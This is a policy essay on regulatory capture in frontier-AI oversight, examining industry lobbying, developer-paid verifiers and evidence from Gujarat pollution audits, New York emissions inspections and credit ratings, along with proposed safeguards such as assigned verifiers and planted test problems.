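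Stigler had better evidence about trucks, which were taking business from the railroads by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Protecting the roads can't explain that difference, because a heavy truck does the same damage however many stations it serves. Stigler considered it beyond dispute that the railroads had influenced these rules.

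The public interest is harder to identify in AI. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking for it in the laws Congress has passed, but Congress hasn't passed one on frontier models. The experts in Wei's interviews named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, innovation and privacy. Delaying a model's release might serve one of these goals and hurt another. Carpenter also describes capture as a matter of degree, so a company may have shaped one rule in its favor without controlling the whole agency.

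Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that AI companies' influence seriously threatens the rule of law. They searched news articles about major AI events for methods that companies use to shape policy, and matched those methods to 27 known patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. They also compare the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. This is useful evidence of what companies do, but news reports of lobbying don't establish that a rule would have been different without the lobbying.

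### The campaign against state laws

The technology industry has openly asked Congress to override state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, claims that this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the group's chief economist expects $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. So about 94% of the claimed saving depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow AI adoption.

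The industry has lost most of these fights. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive. The industry's intent was clear in these cases, but legislators didn't do what it wanted, so the cases don't meet the test.

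The White House is a stronger candidate for capture. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. This moved policy toward what the industry wanted, five months after the Senate had rejected a similar idea almost unanimously. But Trump may have wanted it anyway, for example because he thinks state rules will help China catch up. Records of his staff's meetings with companies, or drafts that companies had written, would be much better evidence of capture than the timing.

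Money may also give companies influence. Wei and colleagues report that in 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One expert said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such a threat might lead a politician to drop a bill even if the firm never gave them any money. Another expert mentioned a trade association that spent $25 million advertising the benefits of AI.

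Campaign filings can show who gave money to which committee, but not whether the money changed anyone's vote. A donor may support candidates who already agree with it. Better evidence would be that legislators changed their position after receiving donations, while similar legislators who received none did not. Trahan made her bill less favorable to the industry's campaign against state laws after its spending on the 2026 midterms, whatever the amount.

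### When developers ask for rules

OpenAI has asked for some regulation. In September 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the FRONTIER Act's compulsory independent audits, though the company didn't endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had supported state AI laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessments of developers.

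Under the July text, only the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier. The requirement would cost OpenAI money and spare start-ups, so it would be a poor way to burden smaller competitors, which some suspect is OpenAI's aim. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has warned generally against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat".

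Alternatively, OpenAI may have wanted weak rules. It might have accepted one set of audits in exchange for the July bill's limits on state laws, but Trahan's new version would remove most of that benefit. If OpenAI keeps supporting the audits even when states can go further, that would suggest it wasn't mainly trying to escape state laws. If it turns against them, the suspicion that it wanted weak rules would be much stronger.

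OpenAI might also want to turn its existing practices into law. A former congressional staffer told Wei that this lets a large company avoid spending more on compliance while forcing competitors to match its practices. Something similar may have happened in the cotton industry. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large companies stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and he suggested that they valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits might also have lasted because the public liked them or because American laws are hard to change.

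The same difficulty arises with Anthropic. Amodei's September plan included outside evaluators for every leading developer and restrictions on chip sales to China. The restrictions would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Someone might propose both measures out of sincere fear of a catastrophe or to protect a lead.

Ferguson's warning is reasonable, but it isn't evidence against any particular bill. People can use the fear of capture to get rid of rules they dislike. Wei and colleagues cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped justify deregulating taxis and ride services. They also doubt the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture. Ferguson is investigating AI companies himself, so he doesn't seem to be simply taking their side.

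A better way to judge a bill is to ask who would pay for it, who would escape it, and how much danger it would remove. A developer's support is a reason to read the exemptions carefully, but not a good reason to reject a requirement that would make models safer.

### Whether private regulators are harder to capture

Ball uses the risk of capture as an argument against a single government regulator. He worries more about doctors, lawyers, teachers and other professionals whose work AI may replace than about AI developers. These professionals could ask the regulator to require, for example, that a licensed lawyer review any legal advice an AI gives. Ball is less worried about developers because he thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shield them from competition in recent decades.

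This wouldn't be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the AI regulator doesn't oversee lawyers, but it could harm the public in the same way. A narrow law would prevent much of it, because an agency that may consider only mass casualties and very large economic losses has no power to protect lawyers from competition.

R Street Institute makes a broader argument based on the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which a self-interested industry and sincere campaigners want the same rule for different reasons. The name comes from bans on alcohol sales, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because they sell alcohol illegally. R Street Institute compares AI safety groups to the Baptists and large developers to the bootleggers, and concludes that private governance may be better. It expects private regulators that give poor assurances to lose business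 to competitors, because customers will stop trusting them.

That threat does little for people who aren't customers, such as most potential victims of a pandemic, because they have no business to take elsewhere. The R Street Institute also mentions credit rating agencies as an example of private governance, but Hadfield and Clark cite the agencies' role in the 2008 financial crisis as a warning.

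Companies can influence private regulators in many of the same ways as public ones. Wei and colleagues report that AI auditors speak at the same events as the companies they may audit, and that industry has more people and money to commit to the committees that write technical standards. Both kinds of regulator also need staff who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for developers.

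Competition between private regulators could even make capture easier. A developer that dislikes a private regulator's decision may be able to switch to another, whereas it can only change a government agency's decision by persuading the agency or a court. To counter this, Ball proposes that if the government revokes a private regulator's licence for negligence, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a regulator with a reputation for leniency.

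Suppose a lenient regulator saves a developer $10 million a year, and losing the protection would cost the developer $40 million. The developer should choose the lenient regulator unless the chance of revocation is above 25% a year. Officials might rarely be that strict, because revoking a licence would also punish careful developers. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants officials to use it only for serious misconduct. Companies would also lobby the officials who grant and revoke licences, so private governance would still leave a government body that companies might capture.

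Capture of a private regulator would probably also be harder to detect. Federal agencies generally have to publish proposed rules, invite comments and consider them, so Tran and colleagues could compare thousands of submissions. A private regulator might write its standards after undisclosed conversations. A law could require it to publish its drafts and disclose its meetings, but Ball wants few restrictions on how private regulators work.

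The risk of capture is a good reason to avoid relying on one body that hears mostly from developers. It is a reason to prefer private bodies to public ones only if the private bodies are more open and less dependent on the industry.

### What might protect a regulator

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. A law could require officials to publish their meetings with developers, and companies to report whom they paid to lobby and on which bills. These records would help journalists and rival groups, and would provide some of the evidence needed to apply Carpenter and Moss's test. However, most of the experts Wei interviewed doubted that transparency rules alone would do much to curb industry's influence. Published records wouldn't help an official who had nobody outside the company to ask whether its claims were true.

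A government with its own technical staff could check such claims. Wei and colleagues recommend more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology and for independent researchers. It matters who pays, because technology companies have funded some of the technical advisers in Congress. One expert said that more technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. In those cases, the advisers may have spotted a bad idea or absorbed the industry's view, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

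Governments can also make officials wait before they take a job with a company they regulated. Ball suggests similar limits for private regulators, such as requiring employees to sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who recently left the industry from regulators' boards, and capping by law the proportion of staff with industry experience. Such limits are easy to check, but they shrink an already small group of qualified people. A regulator that hired nobody from a frontier developer might have to rely even more on what developers told it.

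Having several agencies review models could make capture harder if each had its own staff and sources of information. The NSA cares about foreign hackers, while the Commerce Department also wants American companies to sell their products. A developer that won over one would still face the other. But if a developer could choose which agency reviewed its model, it would pick the friendlier one, and if every agency had to approve, a single captured agency could keep a competitor's model off the market. It might be better for one agency to decide and for another to have the right to see the evidence and publish any disagreement.

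Consumer advocates address the imbalance that Stigler described. No citizen will spend much time on a $6 loss, but the government could pay someone to argue on behalf of all 340 million. This advocate could have access to confidential test results and the right to challenge a weak rule in court. Since the president might appoint someone who agreed with the developers, the advocate would need a fixed term and a protected budget.

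An advocate also has to get involved early. An expert at a European think tank told Wei that the period before a law is drafted may matter most, because the first draft fixes how people think about the problem. Public comments come later and often change little. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Involving more people early would take time, which Wei and colleagues recognise is a real drawback when AI is changing so quickly.

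## Whether verifiers chosen and paid by developers stay independent

Companies can win over a public regulator without paying it, but a private verifier is under more direct pressure because, in most current proposals, the developer it examines hires and pays it. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. A verifier that wants repeat business benefits when clients like its reports, and a developer that expects a bad report can look for a more lenient verifier. Weil therefore expects competition to produce easier tests, rather than the better ones that supporters of private verification hope for. He accepts that verifiers also fear for their reputations and licences, but thinks the incentive to be lenient is likely to be stronger.

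A verifier's temptation to pass a doubtful model depends partly on how many clients it has. Suppose it has two frontier developers as clients, each paying $10 million a year. If it fails one developer's model and loses that client, it still earns $10 million. If it passes the model, it earns $20 million, unless the government finds out and revokes its licence, which leaves it with nothing. Passing the model therefore pays better on average unless the chance of discovery is above 50%. A verifier with 100 such clients would lose only 1% of its income by being honest, so a 2% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. The FRONTIER Act's top tier has only about five developers, so its verifiers would be much closer to the two-client case. The government might also take years to discover a hidden catastrophic risk, if it ever did.

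Defenders of paid verifiers often mention Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which manufacturers now pay to test their electrical products. Weil points out that fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, because they had to pay when a building burned down. The people who buy an electrical product are also usually the ones it could hurt, so they want a mark they can trust. But an AI agent that breaks into another company's network may harm neither its developer nor its user. A faulty heater can also burn down a neighbor's house, but outsiders probably bear a much larger share of the risk from frontier AI.

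Evaluators can also depend on developers without taking their money. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. An evaluator that criticises a developer too harshly might be denied access to the developer's next model. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* claims that evaluation organisations sometimes have an incentive to side with AI companies against regulation. A law that guaranteed evaluators access would remove much of this pressure.

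### Why paying for violations can fail

Using game theory, *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) found that rewarding verifiers for every violation they catch, in order to make them stricter, can backfire.

The model has a government, 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. The companies race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that costs it the prize. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tools. In the main example, a regulator that invests catches 60% of careless companies, and one that doesn't catches none. A careless company that gets caught has to slow down to half the speed of a careful one. Companies see how much effort their regulator makes before deciding how careful to be. Over time, regulators and companies copy whatever has worked best for others like them.

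Bova and colleagues are most interested in what they call the dilemma zone, where companies tend to be careless even though they would do better if they were all careful. If carelessness makes a company s times as fast and p is the risk of disaster, then without a regulator the zone is roughly

1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s)

If careless companies are 1.5 times as fast, the zone runs from a 33% to a 78% risk. Below 33%, for the companies as a group, the extra speed is worth the danger. Above 78%, companies are careful without a regulator. In between, the speed is no longer worth the danger to the group, but companies stay careless because a careful company would lose the race to a careless one.

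The government could pay regulators a bounty for each careless company they catch. Or it could pay every regulator and take the money back from any that missed a careless company, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. The table shows a regulator's profit in their example, where good tools cost 1 and the government pays 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, lax regulator |
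|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because companies can see what kind of regulator they face. Under the bounty, a good regulator deters companies from being careless, so it catches nobody and can't recover what it spent on its tools. A bigger bounty wouldn't help, because the regulator still wouldn't collect it. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies become careless again.

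Under the vigilant incentive, a good regulator is paid for keeping companies careful, while a lax one has to return its money. If lax regulators catch nothing, the payment only has to be slightly more than the cost of good tools. But if companies become careful out of habit, a lax regulator earns more than a good one, so some regulators cut their spending and carelessness can return.

Bounties might also lead a regulator to exaggerate violations to get paid, and a public ranking that credited verifiers for catching developers could have the same effect. On the other hand, few firms may want to enter a business where one missed violation could ruin them.

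The vigilant incentive works only if somebody discovers what the regulators missed. Bova and colleagues therefore want the government to keep up with the newest AI systems and monitor companies itself. The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences is a little like a vigilant incentive because it punishes verifiers for problems they fail to report, but that threat is weak if nobody else is looking for them.

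Bova and colleagues also compare private regulators with a government regulator that is equally good at catching careless companies. The government regulator removes all carelessness in the dilemma zone, but it also punishes companies when the extra speed is worth the risk. Private regulators punish those companies less, because they tend to give up where they can't deter anyone. That looks like an advantage in the basic model, where a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. In that model, even a 70% chance of disaster would count as worth taking if carelessness made companies four times as fast. When Bova and colleagues add large enough harms to outsiders, too much regulation is no longer an important concern. So for catastrophes, their comparison gives little reason to prefer private regulators.

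The model also leaves out Weil's concern that a client could corrupt its verifier. In the model, companies don't choose their verifiers and the government pays the incentives, so it explains only how a verifier could become lazy. Bova and colleagues expect that in a real market, companies would pay more to verifiers they thought would judge them favorably. A government would then have to offer honest verifiers more than developers offered lenient ones.

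### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

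Some factories kept the old arrangement for comparison, and their audits were very inaccurate. The auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in the air, but when independent testers measured the same factories toward the end of the two-year experiment, 59% of the readings were above it. The auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the independent readings fell in that range. Some auditors probably never took the measurements. The average audit cost about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper one for a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000.

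The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, Duflo and her colleagues chose the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent testers returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, so the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

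Under the old system, about 29% of all readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limits. The new arrangement cut this by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't just be the result of more honest firms volunteering. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

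Because the factories got all the changes at once, Duflo and colleagues can't say exactly how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests they helped. Duflo and colleagues also think the changes depend on one another. For instance, if a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work.

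This is strong evidence that the same auditor can be honest or dishonest depending on who hires and pays it. But pollution is much easier to check than catastrophic risk. The second team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney in the same way, usually within a couple of weeks. A second team could also rerun a hacking test on an AI model, or search the developer's records for break-ins that the first team didn't report. It couldn't measure the chance of a catastrophe, so the Gujarat method would help least with the FRONTIER Act's central judgment of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

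Gujarat's regulator was also willing to act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about 10% of the factories. An honest report on a frontier model might have much less effect if the developer expected the government to ignore it.

### Car inspections and credit ratings

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and sets the price of the test, so garages can't compete by offering discounts, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 to see whether competition made them more lenient.

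The study found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher, after adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and neighborhood. About 7% of cars failed, so this increase is equivalent to passing roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The study wasn't an experiment, but other patterns support the explanation that competition made garages more lenient. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, weren't more lenient when other garages were nearby. New garages, which needed customers most, responded more strongly to competition than established ones did.

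The garages had more to gain than the test fee, which was only $11 in most of the state. A regular customer could be worth thousands of dollars in repairs, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. An AI verifier could have a similar motive if it also sold security advice to the developers it examined. A ban on such side business would be fairly easy to write and enforce.

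Limiting the number of garages wouldn't have solved the problem. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of older testing equipment in which 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed were fraudulently passed. The effect of one more competitor is small by comparison. Even a garage with no competitors nearby wants its customers to come back for repairs. This suggests that licensing only two or three AI verifiers wouldn't make them strict. A government could watch them much more closely than it can watch 11,000 garages, but each verifier would have far more to lose from one unhappy client than a garage does.

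Credit rating agencies are probably a closer comparison. Companies that issue bonds pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay, and investors rely on the rating. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that ratings rose after a third agency entered the bond market. Bennett and colleagues describe this as ratings inflation that gave investors less accurate information.

Duflo and colleagues mention two other studies from 2011 that examine the conflict of interest more directly. One compared two teams inside the same rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt judged more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid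 agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Like AI verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, the main credit rating agencies are few and have very large clients. But some companies default on their bonds every year, so investors can eventually check how good the ratings were. If generous ratings persisted despite these checks, a generous assessment of catastrophic AI risk could persist much longer.

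Competition doesn't always have this effect. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that even a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if the firms respond to new competitors by specialising. AI verifiers might do this, with one concentrating on biology and another on cyberattacks. A developer that disliked the biology specialist's report would then have few others to turn to. But under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge all of a developer's precautions, so firms competing for that work could still be under pressure to please the developer.

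### Changing who chooses and who pays

The present laws and bills keep the main feature that failed in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat experiment | California's 2026 laws | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier | Researchers, by random draw | The company | The developer |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The company may pay, at market rates | The developer, subject to future rules |
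| What a lenient verifier risks | Lower pay | Removal from the state's list | Loss of its licence |

Weil describes a milder version of the same idea in Connecticut, a pilot under which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help developers in court but would not fully protect them from liability.

If the government assigned verifiers, developers could no longer shop for a lenient one. The Commerce Department could draw a verifier for each of the five largest developers and keep it in place for two years, whether or not the developer liked its reports. However, this would weaken one of Hadfield and Clark's main arguments for private regulators, that they will invent better tools to win clients. The government could restore some of that incentive by giving more assignments to the verifiers that did the best work.

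Assignment would work well with pooled fees, where each developer pays into a fund that pays verifiers enough to do the job properly. The Gujarat audits show why the rate matters, since clients who don't want accurate audits won't pay what they cost. A verifier that depends on a public fund might try to please officials instead, for example by approving a model the administration wanted released. An independent board with a fixed budget could reduce that risk.

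SB 813 takes a smaller step by forbidding payments that depend on the result. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to a similar safeguard, charging for their ratings upfront. An issuer could no longer withhold payment for a rating it disliked, but it could still choose another agency the next time. Under SB 813, an AI developer could likewise choose another verifier.

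California's AB 1405 adds rules on conflicts of interest. According to Mondaq, auditors may not take a job if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. These rules should prevent some obvious conflicts. Read strictly, they might also exclude a verifier that earned most of its income from one developer, but under SB 813 companies are plainly meant to pay their verifiers. The registration requirement starts only in 2029, but Governor Newsom's September 18 order gives the state until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs, which makes it more likely that some will be working that year.

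Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. They also recommend standard contract terms that would make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Rotation, which requires developers to change verifiers every few years, may do little by itself. Gujarat barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, but the audits were still mostly worthless to the regulator. The factory also chose the next auditor, so a lenient firm could move on to another client. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for companies' financial auditors, but the 2002 reforms did not include it. In frontier AI, rotation would also replace people who had spent months learning how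 a developer's systems work. If there were only two or three verifiers, the developer would soon return to the first one.

### Checking the verifiers' work

Repeat tests would help however verifiers are paid. If five developers each received two reports a year, rechecking 20% of them, as in Gujarat, would cover only two reports. The government could afford to recheck part of every report instead. The second team should include people who don't know the first team's results and who use some different methods, so that the two teams are less likely to miss the same problems.

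A government could also plant problems for verifiers to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A developer working with the government could give a test model a hidden ability or remove a safeguard without telling the verifier. If the government planted 20 such problems over several years, a verifier that catches 90% would find about 18, and one that catches 60% would find about 12. The government could then tell a good verifier from a bad one without waiting for an accident. Planting problems would also help with the vigilant incentive, because the government would know about at least some of the problems a verifier had missed. The main difficulty is that planted problems may be easier to find than the ones that could cause a catastrophe.

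Making verifiers liable for their mistakes would help in fewer cases. The FRONTIER Act mostly protects them from lawsuits, but even without that protection, a testing firm worth $50 million couldn't pay for a $2 billion accident. A fixed penalty for a false report would be more useful, because the government could collect the money as soon as it proved that the verifier had misreported a test, even if nobody had been hurt.

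Weil would replace the verifiers with liability insurers, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims. An insurer could hire the same specialists and would want them to be right. American car insurers fund an institute that rates vehicles on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, since insurers pay when drivers hit someone. For ordinary accidents, an insurer is better than a verifier that depends on the developer's fees and loses nothing when it is wrong.

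But Weil concedes that for the most extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the losses would be far more than it could pay. The developer would also still choose its insurer, so it could look for one that ignored those risks and charged less. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He adds that the precautions against smaller accidents, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, also reduce the danger of a catastrophe. That seems right for agents that escape from their tests, but less convincing for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since such a model might cause no insurance claims before the first attack.

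Licence revocation needs someone to enforce it. New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 audits of garages in 2010, some of them undercover, and revoked 66 licences, affecting well under 1% of garages. Leniency was still common enough for Bennett and colleagues to detect. Gujarat could also decertify auditors who filed false reports, but this evidently didn't deter many of them.

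Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could revoke a verifier's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They model it on the body Congress created in 2002 to oversee the accounting firms that audit public companies. That body can decide which firms may do this work, investigate them and fine them.

Weil doubts that this kind of supervision can fix paid verification. If a public body had enough expertise and independence to check the verifiers' work, he argues, there would be much less reason to hire them. He has a point about independence, since developers would lobby the supervisor too. But checking a verifier takes fewer people than doing its job. The supervisor could repeat selected tests and plant a few problems for the verifier to find, without examining every model in full. It would need its own access to the models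 and the developers' records, because a verifier's report wouldn't show what the verifier had missed.
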